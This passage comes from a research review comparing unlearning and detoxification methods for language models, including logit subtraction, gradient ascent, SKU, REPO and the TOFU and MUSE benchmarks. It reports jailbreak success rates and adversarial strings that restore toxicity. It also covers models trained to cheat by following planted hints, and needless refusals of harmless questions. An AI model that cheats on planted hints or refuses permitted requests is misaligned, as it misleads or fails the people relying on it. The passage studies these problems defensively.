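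The safe prompt was essential. Zhao and colleagues removed it from two uncensored models and subtracted the logits under the harmful prompt from those under no prompt. Only 10% to 23% of the answers were harmless. When they kept the safe prompt and removed the harmful one instead, 68% to 98% were harmless.

That is the opposite of the DExperts result, in which the toxic model mattered most. This is probably because an uncensored chatbot already complies with harmful requests, so telling it to comply hardly changes its logits and leaves almost nothing to subtract. Eldan and Russinovich had the same problem with names from the Harry Potter books.

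### When subtraction ruins harmless answers

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, ran a simpler test of subtraction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot. Their auxiliary was an uncensored version of the same model, prompted to be harmful. When they raised α from 0 to 1 on BeaverTails, a set of safety-test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 6.6%. But on answers that had needed no correction, a quality score based on comparisons with GPT-4o fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

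Rewriting the subtraction formula shows why. With a for the auxiliary's logits,

z − α · a = (1 − α) · [z + (α / (1 − α)) · (z − a)]

The factor in front only changes the temperature. The bracket is a DExperts-style correction, with the main model as its own expert and a strength of α/(1 − α). The strength is 1 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 0.75, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1. At α = 1, only the difference z − a remains, so a token to which both models assign a very low probability can score as high as one to which both assign a high probability.

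Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this by using α = 0.5 and always choosing the token with the highest corrected logit, which makes the temperature irrelevant. They also found that safety got worse when α was too large. In the CARE experiment, some of the drop in harmful answers may be due to answers being too garbled to be useful.

Hu and colleagues then applied the correction only where a separate guard model detected harm. The software holds back the most recent 40 tokens while the guard checks them. If the guard detects harm, the software deletes them and generates them again with the correction, up to five times. At α = 1, harmful answers fell further, to 4.6%, and the overall quality score was 49.6 instead of almost 0. Much of the improvement comes from the guard, because it can reject repeated attempts. Having the model write a short criticism of its own answer, without any subtraction,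 did slightly better, with 4.5% harmful answers and a quality score of 56.0.

### Removing toxicity from training text

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a toxic reference model to clean text rather than to correct a chatbot's answers. To make the reference model, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights on hate speech. They then had a larger Qwen model rewrite the same hate speech in acceptable language, using the small model's logits to correct the larger model's.

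Their "soft" contrastive decoding adjusts the correction at every step. When the two models' probabilities differ more, it lowers the logits of more tokens and lowers them further. It lowers only tokens to which the toxic model gives a higher probability than the main model does. The amount subtracted is a multiple of the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. This is slightly odd, because adding a constant to all of the toxic model's logits would change the correction without changing that model's probabilities.

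Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four other models on the rewritten text and tested them on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. They also applied DExperts to the same models. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Untreated | DExperts | Fine-tuned on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% (17.5) | 48% (18.1) | 18% (21.5) |
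| Llama 2 7B | 59% (7.5) | 45% (10.6) | 16% (18.4) |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% (16.7) | 60% (26.7) | 16% (22.9) |
| Falcon-7B | 59% (10.7) | 29% (28.2) | 13% (25.0) |

DExperts did much worse here than in the original experiment. The two experiments used different prompts, toxicity scorers and main models, so their figures don't contradict each other, but the original drop from 52% to 13% is evidently not typical. The best result here, on Falcon-7B, came with the largest loss of fluency.

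The rewritten text reduced toxicity far more, but diversity fell by roughly half on most of the models and MMLU scores fell by one to four percentage points. With text that the Qwen model rewrote from instructions alone, GPT-2 XL's toxicity was 48%, and adding the logit correction lowered it to 26%. Choosing among three rewrites by a score that combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning raised it slightly, to 28%. The 18% in the table comes from the full method, which samples rewrites at several temperatures.

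The correction became almost useless when the rewriting model had 7 billion weights and the toxic model still had 0.5 billion. This fits the earlier evidence that a small auxiliary model becomes less useful for correcting a larger one as the gap in size grows. But the larger model may also have followed the rewriting instructions well enough to need little correction.

### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

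Most gradient-based experiments on harmful answers use PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Yao and colleagues trained three models with gradient ascent on its harmful answers and a KL term on harmless questions, then asked them 200 harmful questions from outside the training set. Harmful answers fell from 53% to 3% on OPT-1.3B, from 52.5% to 4% on OPT-2.7B and from 51.5% to 1% on Llama 2 7B. After ordinary fine-tuning on books instead, 34.5% of answers were harmful on OPT-1.3B, 16% on OPT-2.7B and 52.5% on Llama 2 7B.

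For both OPT models, more than 80% of the text generated in reply to harmful questions repeated a single character, and the researchers marked its fluency as "not meaningful". Adding the loss on mismatched answers restored varied text on OPT-1.3B but not on the two larger models. With this loss added, 7% of OPT-1.3B's answers were still harmful.

Liu and colleagues, the developers of SKU, used the same dataset and overlapping models but had GPT-4 judge the answers. These are their results for Llama 2 7B:

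| Method | Harmful answers to new questions | Perplexity on normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 51% | 15.8 |
| Task vector | 39% | 72.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | Over 1,000 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 5% | Over 1,000 |
| SKU | 3.5% | 24.9 |
| SKU without random harmful answers | 32% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the loss on normal prompts | 6% | 30.5 |

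Both teams found that gradient ascent nearly eliminates harmful answers, but they disagree about how much it damages answers to normal questions. Yao and colleagues reported that these answers remained about as good as before, while in the SKU experiments they were unreadable. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues kept their KL term in every version, whereas the SKU paper's description of its baselines mentions no such term. The SKU comparison may therefore make gradient ascent look worse than it has to be.

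SKU's success came mainly from training the harmful model on harmful answers to the wrong questions. Without this step, 32% of answers stayed harmful. This supports the idea that a model trained to be subtracted needs examples of many kinds of harm, although these answers also increased the total amount of harmful training text.

Leaving out SKU's loss on normal prompts made normal answers somewhat less fluent on all three models tested. This loss term therefore seems to help a little, but it is unclear why, because the published formula has the extra minus sign.

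SKU's answers to normal questions had good perplexity and were readable, but they were quite different from the original model's. On BLEURT, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, they scored −1.2 against the original model's answers. Gradient ascent scored −2.1, and the original model scored 0.85.

### Jailbreaks, and forgetting everything else

Newer chatbots refuse most openly harmful questions, so recent experiments focus more on jailbreaks. *Exclusive Unlearning* compared several methods on four small chat models from the Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. The models also had to keep or improve their medical knowledge. Gradient ascent, SKU and another method used 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and DPO used 40,000 pairs of answers.

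Exclusive Unlearning needs no harmful examples. The model generates its own text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution while teaching it medical answers. This should remove everything the model learned outside medicine, including harmful behaviour. If the model's output for a request is close to uniform, the software replaces it with a fixed refusal.

Gradient ascent reduced harmful answers to plain harmful questions to 0% on all four models. Under 20 kinds of jailbreak that the models had not seen in training, the results were very different. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one of the two test sets:

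| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| SKU | 11.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

On three of the models, more jailbreaks succeeded after gradient ascent than on the original versions. Medical training had made these models more vulnerable, and gradient ascent reversed only part of that increase. The paper's proposed explanation, based on the models' activations, is that a jailbreak's wording moves a harmful question closer to ordinary requests, where gradient ascent on plainly harmful questions has had little effect.

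SKU resisted jailbreaks better than gradient ascent on every model, using the same harmful examples, but its scores for summarising patients' questions were only about half those of gradient ascent. Of these experiments, this comes closest to testing a reversed loss against gradient ascent, although SKU subtracts weights rather than logits. None of these studies compares gradient ascent on harmful prompts with a toxic reference model that has learned flat logits on harmless text, as in ULD, and it is unclear whether any other study does.

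Exclusive Unlearning stopped nearly every jailbreak by removing most other abilities. OLMo 2 7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%. That loss may be acceptable in a medical assistant, but the method is of little use for making a general chatbot that doesn't insult people.

### Losses designed for toxicity

A method that removes dangerous knowledge may do little against toxic language. Atil and colleagues found that a training objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge cut toxicity by only 2–3%, whereas one designed for toxicity cut it by 6–24%. This may be because toxicity isn't confined to a particular subject the way knowledge about a virus is.

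Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, designed REPO specifically for toxic text. They pair a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. A small additional network classifies the continuation as toxic or harmless from the language model's activations at each token, and training changes the language model so that this classification fails. A KL term holds the model's predictions on the harmless continuation close to those of the frozen initial model.

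They compared REPO with four other weight-changing methods on RealToxicityPrompts, using average scores from Perspective API:

| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| REPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.33 | 0.41 |

RMU and circuit breakers alter a model's activations, and their developers first used them on hazardous knowledge. The two methods did worse than REPO and DPO on both models, which agrees with the finding by Atil and colleagues. But NPO did well on GPT-2 and nearly failed on Gemma 2B, so a method's origin doesn't reliably predict its performance.

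On ordinary prompts, REPO reduces toxicity only slightly more than DPO. The gap widened when Sepahvand and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make the unlearned GPT-2 behave like the original. With these strings added to the prompts, the DPO model's toxicity score rose from 0.22 to 0.66, higher than the original model's, while the REPO model's stayed at 0.21. Neither method lowered Gemma 2B's MMLU score. REPO barely changed GPT-2 Small's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 28.0 before unlearning and 28.2 after.

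### A low score from a broken model

A recent experiment on cheating shows that a single measure of bad behaviour can be very misleading. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to follow planted hints on multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer as E. They then tried to remove the habit. Their gradient ascent method raised the loss on answers that followed a hint and lowered it on normal answers to questions without one.

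The cheating rate covers questions that a model answers correctly without a hint, and gives the share for which the hint makes it switch to the planted wrong answer. The other columns show how often the model answers correctly when a hint is present:

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B cheats | GPT-OSS-20B correct | Qwen3-4B cheats | Qwen3-4B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
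| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Training on honest answers | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model has to recover from the middle of a cheating answer. Gradient ascent left Qwen3-4B almost completely unable to answer a question that contained a hint, so its result on cheating, the best of any method, is misleading. On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent left most of the cheating in place.

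Training on honest answers worked much better on both counts. Yao and colleagues justified gradient ascent by assuming that nobody has good answers to train on. That was reasonable for a small team in 2023. Developers can now often have another model write the good answers, as He and colleagues did with GPT-5, so the case for using only bad examples is weaker.

### What the scores measure

Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This covers insults, but polite instructions for a burglary would probably get a low score. Results on RealToxicityPrompts, which uses these scores, are therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot will help with a crime.

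The scorer is unreliable even for insults. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers are far from accurate, partly because they respond to superficial features of the text. Quark has a further problem because the scorer used to evaluate it also supplied its training reward, and a model can learn to raise its score without becoming equally pleasant to people.

Both teams asked people to compare pairs of continuations. Raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic, by ten percentage points. When raters compared Quark with DExperts, they found Quark less toxic in 14% of comparisons, DExperts less toxic in 10%, and no difference in the rest. On story prompts, the figures were 16% for Quark and 7% for DExperts. The raters confirmed the order of the three models, but the gap between Quark and DExperts looks much narrower than 3.5% against 12.8%.

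Part of the reason is that the headline measure counts a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations is. Suppose that every continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation is then

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

GPT-2's 52% gives a p of about 2.9%, compared with about 0.5% for DExperts and about 0.1% for Quark. These figures are rough because real prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke, but they show why a rater who sees one continuation from each model will often see no difference in toxicity. The measure is still useful to a company whose chatbot answers millions of people, because rare failures matter at that scale.

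The automatic judges agree more closely on harmful answers than one might expect. Yao and colleagues used a classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, which could have favoured their method. GPT-4, which judged the SKU experiments, had stricter instructions that counted an irrelevant answer as harmful if it contained sensitive words. Yet the classifier rated 51.5% of the original Llama 2 7B's answers as harmful and GPT-4 rated 55%, and both gave 1% after gradient ascent. The weakness of these scores is that they count whitespace as harmless, so a model that has lost the ability to write gets an excellent score.

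### Refusing harmless requests

A safer model may also refuse more questions it should answer, such as how to kill weeds, what a slur means or how burglars choose houses. None of these tests measures such refusals, so the experiments can't show whether unlearning makes them more common.

The checks on general ability come closest to testing for needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues included safe requests when training both prompts, partly to prevent such refusals. They gave three of their models 100 ordinary instructions and compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Guanaco 7B's win rate fell from 92% to 85%, while those of the two uncensored models hardly changed. But ordinary instructions are far from the border between harmless and harmful, where mistakes are most likely.

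The other results suggest that both approaches carry this risk. In the CARE experiment, constant subtraction of a harmful model destroyed harmless answers, and in the cheating experiment, gradient ascent left Qwen3-4B unable to answer legitimate questions that happened to contain a hint. Under Exclusive Unlearning, the model is meant to refuse almost everything outside its chosen subject. Yao and colleagues took their harmless test questions only from TruthfulQA, which was also the source of their retain set, so even their favourable result is weak evidence of how a model would handle a question on weedkiller.

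## Forgetting measured against retained ability

The experiments on harmful behaviour had no retrained model to compare with. Researchers who study the forgetting of facts can make such a model with little compute, by fine-tuning one copy of a model on a set of new texts and another copy on only part of that set. Most of the published scores for ULD, offset unlearning, UCD and Divergence Decoding come from TOFU and MUSE, two benchmarks built this way.

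### How TOFU scores a model

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial run, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and most of their books had titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, genre and other details in advance.

The original model learns all 4,000 question-answer pairs. It must then forget the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the fictional authors, in tasks called TOFU-1%, TOFU-5% and TOFU-10%. The retrained model learns only the pairs about the other authors.

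One of TOFU's three measures is the probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length. Another is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the right answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's reply. If the right answer is "She was born in Paris" and the model replies "She was born in Oslo", the recall is 80%. Because a wrong answer can share words with the right one, even a model retrained without data on the forgotten authors has a recall of about 40%.

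The third measure, the truth ratio, compares wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

The average is over five wrong answers, and length is measured in tokens. For example, the right answer might be that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and a wrong one that she writes romance. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for the right answer and 0.3 on average for the wrong ones, R is 0.5. A model that can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones gives them similar adjusted probabilities, so its R is about 1.

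Model utility combines the three measures on three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. For these sets, the truth ratio enters as 1 − R, or as zero if R is above 1. Utility is the harmonic mean of the resulting nine numbers:

U = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

A single low score sharply lowers the harmonic mean. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the utility is 0.08.

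Forget quality uses the truth ratios on the forget set. Let F(x) be the share of those questions for which a model's truth ratio is at most x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the unlearned model's curve and the retrained model's:

D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retrained(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two distributions were the same. Zhang and colleagues treat any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

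A p-value depends on both the gap and the number of questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40 with the 40 questions of TOFU-1%, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of TOFU-10%. Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable, and a high score on the smallest task may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports that the result is also highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers.

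### How MUSE scores a model

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. The news task divides BBC articles from after August 2023 into articles to forget, articles to retain and articles that no model trains on. In the books task, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain pages from a fan encyclopedia about them.

MUSE measures forgetting with separate scores rather than a single forget quality. Verbatim memorisation measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original when the model is given the opening words. Knowledge memorisation measures how well the model answers questions about the text. Both are overlap scores, and lower values on the forget set mean more forgetting. The knowledge score on the retain set measures utility. MUSE also measures whether an outsider can tell that the model was once trained on the forgotten text.

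### Perfect forgetting by a broken model

On MUSE News, gradient ascent without a retain term scored 0 for both verbatim and knowledge memorisation, while the retrained model, which never saw the articles, scored 20.8 and 33.1. Gradient ascent also scored 0 on the articles it was supposed to retain, where the retrained model scored 55.0. It had left the model unable to write a sentence, which also prevented it from repeating the news stories it was meant to forget.

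It is harder for a damaged model to score well on TOFU's forget quality, which tests whether the unlearned model's truth ratios are distributed like those of a retrained model. Suppose unlearning leaves a model that gives every token the same probability. Every answer then has the same length-adjusted probability, so the truth ratio is exactly 1 for every question. A retrained model's ratios vary from question to question, so the test would easily detect the difference.

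Damaged models can still pass tests of forgetting. In tests by Ji and colleagues, NPO without a retain term had a forget quality of 0.68 on TOFU-5%, but its utility fell from 0.62 to 0.19. Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain term also produced gibberish after as few as two epochs. One model's answer about an author's future plans began sensibly but ended with "running running running".

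A model can also lose its utility while still writing fluent English. On TOFU-10%, Ji and colleagues used DPO to train a model to say it didn't know about the authors it was meant to forget. The model gave the same kind of reply about the other authors, and its utility was 0.

High utility alone doesn't show that unlearning worked either, since the original model has full utility and has forgotten nothing. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) therefore chooses settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and utility, which is low if either is low. For example, a forget quality of 0.9 and a utility of 0.02 have a harmonic mean of 0.04.

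### Results on the invented authors

Ji and colleagues tested 13 methods on Llama 2 7B. These are some of their results for TOFU-10%, with the overlap scores as percentages:

| Method | Forget quality | Overlap, forgotten authors | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 98.6 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 39.8 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
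| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.009 | 19.6 | 0.17 | 23.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.29 | 25.7 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| Offset unlearning with gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Offset unlearning with NPO | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.2 | 0.48 | 34.8 |
| ULD | 0.48 | 42.6 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

ULD is clearly the better method here because it retained more ability than NPO, with a utility of 0.62 against 0.53 and an overlap on retained authors of 85.9% against 41.1%. The forget quality scores, 0.48 for ULD and 0.29 for NPO, are p-values well above 0.05. The test therefore did not detect a difference between either model and the retrained one, and the ranking of the two scores is mostly noise. ULD scored 0.52 in a separate run.

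Ji and colleagues describe ULD as losing 0% of utility, which is a little generous because its overlap on retained authors fell by 12 percentage points. Utility is a harmonic mean, which changes little when one of its higher numbers falls. This fall alone would lower a utility of 0.62 by less than 0.01.

Merchant and Levy repeated the comparison on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with auxiliaries of 1 billion weights for Divergence Decoding. They used an updated version of the benchmark that gives separate scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score is high if the model treats forgotten text like text it never saw, and utility is relative to the original model's. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

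| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
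| Offset unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The linear version of Divergence Decoding came very close to the retrained model on every score. The rank-based version had a higher overall score than the retrained model, which shows a flaw in the scoring. The formula gives a higher score for forgetting more than a model that never saw the data, as the rank-based version did.

Merchant and Levy's results reverse the ranking of gradient ascent and ULD found by Ji and colleagues. Gradient ascent kept 87% of the model's utility in their tests, but none in those by Ji and colleagues, who trained the weight-changing methods at a fixed learning rate of 0.00001 for up to ten epochs. Merchant and Levy searched for the best settings and chose a learning rate of 0.000002 and three epochs. Gradient ascent can therefore avoid collapse on this benchmark, if the right stopping point can be found.

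ULD's fall is harder to explain. The method depends heavily on paraphrases in its training data, so a re-test with less suitable data could easily underrate it. But a method that works only with carefully prepared data is less useful than its best score suggests.

### Results on news articles

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested UCD on MUSE News, using Llama 2 13B as the main model and 7B auxiliaries. The results are averages over three runs:

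| Method | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |

UCD was within three points of the retrained model on all three measures. NPO forgot more than it needed to and lost about a quarter of the knowledge it should have kept.

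Editing a model's output can still damage knowledge it should keep. Lee and colleagues applied the arithmetic of *Who's Harry Potter?* directly to the probabilities during generation, using a single reinforced copy of the main model and no separate model trained on the retain set. On the news task, verbatim memorisation fell to 19.7, close to the retrained model's 20.8, but knowledge of the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 28.3. On the books task, the same method preserved nearly all the knowledge meant to be retained, but knowledge of the novels fell only from 59.4 to 55.7.

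Divergence Decoding did less well on MUSE News than on TOFU. It was only slightly better than the strongest alternatives at forgetting knowledge, and it was less effective against verbatim memorisation. Merchant and Levy suggest that the auxiliaries help most when questions are complex and the model has to understand them. For text straight from an article, simpler filters can work very well.

The best settings also differed between the two measures. With the smaller auxiliaries, removing the 100 tokens that differed most worked best against verbatim copying, while linear subtraction with α = 0.8 worked best on questions. A developer who wants both has to compromise, so the two best scores together overstate what one system can do.

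The two teams that used MUSE also got different results for larger forget sets and repeated unlearning. Lee and colleagues found that utility fell sharply as the forget set grew to four times its size, and also when they unlearned four sets in succession. In the tests by Merchant and Levy, all methods except gradient ascent with a retain loss handled both about equally well. The difference may be another effect of tuning, since MUSE used one learning rate throughout.

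### Why offset unlearning succeeds in one paper and fails in two

Huang and colleagues concluded that offset unlearning matches or beats direct training of the main model. They used Llama 2 13B with 7B auxiliaries on TOFU-5%. These are the overlap scores for two of the four losses they tested:

| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
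| Retrained model | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent, offset | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Ascent with KL term, direct | 39.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 |
| Ascent with KL term, offset | 39.6 | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 |

Offset unlearning preserved facts about real authors better than direct training did, but it preserved facts about the other invented authors less well. The two methods performed roughly equally overall, and both did badly, losing about half of their overlap on authors they were supposed to remember.

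The researchers behind each method also had different rules for deciding which version of a model to report:

| Experiment | Reported version |
|---|---|
| Offset unlearning | Trained for five epochs, at a learning rate that makes the overlap on forgotten authors match retraining |
| ULD | The epoch with the highest forget quality, out of ten |
| MUSE | The first epoch with less retained knowledge than the retrained model, or else the tenth |
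| UCD | For UCD, the best of four values of α |
| Divergence Decoding | The best from a search over settings |

Huang and colleagues' rule makes the comparison fair in one respect, because every method forgets equally as measured by overlap. It also rules out learning rates that make a model collapse, because a collapsed model's overlap would be far below the target. The rule in the ULD experiments does not account for utility, so if a method's forget quality keeps rising slightly while its utility disappears, the table reports the version that has lost its utility.

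A result from Ji and colleagues shows that a model can pass one measure of forgetting and fail another. On TOFU-5%, offset unlearning with NPO had an overlap of 37.3% on the forgotten authors and a utility of 0.59. Huang and colleagues aimed for an overlap of 38.9%, so the model would count as a success by their rule. But its forget quality was 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a total failure. The model no longer repeated the answers, but the relative probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers still differed from those of a model that had never learned about these authors.

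Ji and colleagues also wrote their own version of offset unlearning, because they found no official code, and trained it at the same learning rate as the other baselines. These choices probably don't explain its collapse, because Merchant and Levy tuned the learning rate and still found a utility of 0.13. In their tests, gradient ascent applied directly to the main model did far better. The two independent failures suggest that offset unlearning is fragile outside the conditions in which its developers tested it.

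The MUSE rule stopped training once the model's score on retained news articles fell by more than 0.2 points, from the original model's 55.2 to below the retrained model's 55.0. Gradient ascent still ended at 0, so the model must have lost all of its retained knowledge in the single epoch between one check and the next. Checking after every few steps would probably have produced a better model.

### What the auxiliary models already know

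UCD and Divergence Decoding have an advantage over gradient ascent because they use a small model trained on the retain set but not the forget set. On TOFU, this model is a smaller version of the retrained model that the benchmark uses as its standard for successful unlearning. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. The version with a retain loss normally uses one retain example for each forget example, or 400 of the 3,600 available on TOFU-10%.

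Maini and colleagues wanted the computation needed for unlearning to grow in proportion to the forget set. Divergence Decoding doesn't meet this requirement, because one auxiliary learns all 4,000 pairs and the other learns the whole retain set, however few authors the model has to forget. The computation is still modest. On TOFU-10%, measured as weights times examples, one epoch for both 1-billion-weight auxiliaries takes about as much computation as one epoch of gradient ascent with a retain loss on the 8-billion-weight model (7,600 billion against 6,400 billion). The method's advantage therefore comes from the information the auxiliaries have rather than from extra computation.

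In a fairer test, Suriyakumar and colleagues replaced the clean small model with one that had learned the forget set and then unlearned it through whichever form of NPO had worked best on the task. UCD still forgot better than the NPO model alone, without losing utility. When they used gradient ascent instead of NPO, UCD brought no meaningful improvement. UCD therefore keeps part of its advantage without a clean model, but only if a gradient-based method has already unlearned the forget set reasonably well.

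Access to the retain set may also inflate utility. When UCD corrected Llama 2 70B on TOFU, its utility was about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model that unlearning aims to imitate. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the higher score to contrastive decoding, which tends to improve text. It may also be higher because UCD adds the logits of a model fine-tuned on the retain set, and a third of the numbers in the utility score come from that set. They could not run NPO at this size because it needed too much memory, so there is no gradient-based result for comparison.

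ULD needs no clean model, and its extra training data did not help the baselines. But Ji and colleagues left the baselines' retain weight at 1. Zhang and colleagues had found that NPO worked best at 2, so tuning the weight might have narrowed the gap.

Suriyakumar and colleagues chose α using the same scores they reported, as did Merchant and Levy. This usually makes a method look better than it would on new questions. The effect is probably small for Divergence Decoding, whose overall score on TOFU stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 for every value of α tested from 1.3 to 4.

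A more serious problem is that forget quality and the privacy scores require a retrained model, and a developer who had one would use that model instead. Without one, a developer can't choose α or a stopping point as these experiments did, so the published scores show what each method can achieve with guidance that would be missing in practice.

### Forgetting too much

Over-unlearning means making a model less likely to produce the forgotten material than a model that never learned it. MUSE detects this with an attack meant to distinguish forgotten articles from articles the model never saw. The attack uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens in each article, which are usually higher if the model has trained on that article.

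Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. If the model treats them alike, A is about 0.5. Lee and colleagues define privacy leakage as

100 · (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / A_retrained

On the news task, A was 0.47 for the retrained model and almost 0 for the original, which gives the original a leakage of about −100. Negative leakage means that a model has forgotten too little, and positive leakage means that it has forgotten too much. NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss scored 106, or an A of about 0.97. The model gave the forgotten articles such low probabilities that an attacker could recognise them almost every time. NPO with a KL retain loss scored −96, and the model had barely changed from the original.

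Oddly, plain gradient ascent scored closest to zero of all eight methods on the news task, at 5.2. An attacker can learn little from a model that assigns equally low probability to all text. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured 59.0 for gradient ascent on a larger model and 9.6 for UCD. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack's results can vary quite a lot between random samples, so small differences in this score mean little.

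Forget quality can also fall when a method forgets too much. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports cases on TOFU-10% where forget quality peaked and then fell as training continued.

With a logit correction, a developer can control this directly through α. These are results from Merchant and Levy for linear Divergence Decoding on TOFU:

| α | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
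|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| *Retrained model* | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Privacy is best at about α = 1.5, where the forgetting score is close to the retrained model's. At higher α, the model forgets more, but the forgotten authors become easier to pick out. The overall score hardly changes because the gain in forgetting offsets the losses elsewhere.

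A method can change weights without over-unlearning. *GROM* (2026) calculates an edit to a few layers in one step, without gradient training, and had a privacy leakage of −3.8 on MUSE News. The edit took 0.3 minutes, while the gradient-based methods took 18 minutes or more.

### From forgotten facts to harmful behaviour

Maini and colleagues left harmful behaviour out of TOFU because they considered making models follow human values a separate field. Some of their findings should still apply to it. Gradient ascent should be as unstable when unlearning insults as when unlearning biographies, and a logit correction should still need a well-chosen α.

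The methods may well rank differently on harmful behaviour, because suitable auxiliary models are much harder to train for insults or help with crimes than for 20 invented authors. Merchant and Levy propose training one auxiliary model on toxic text to make a language model less toxic, but only as a possible use.

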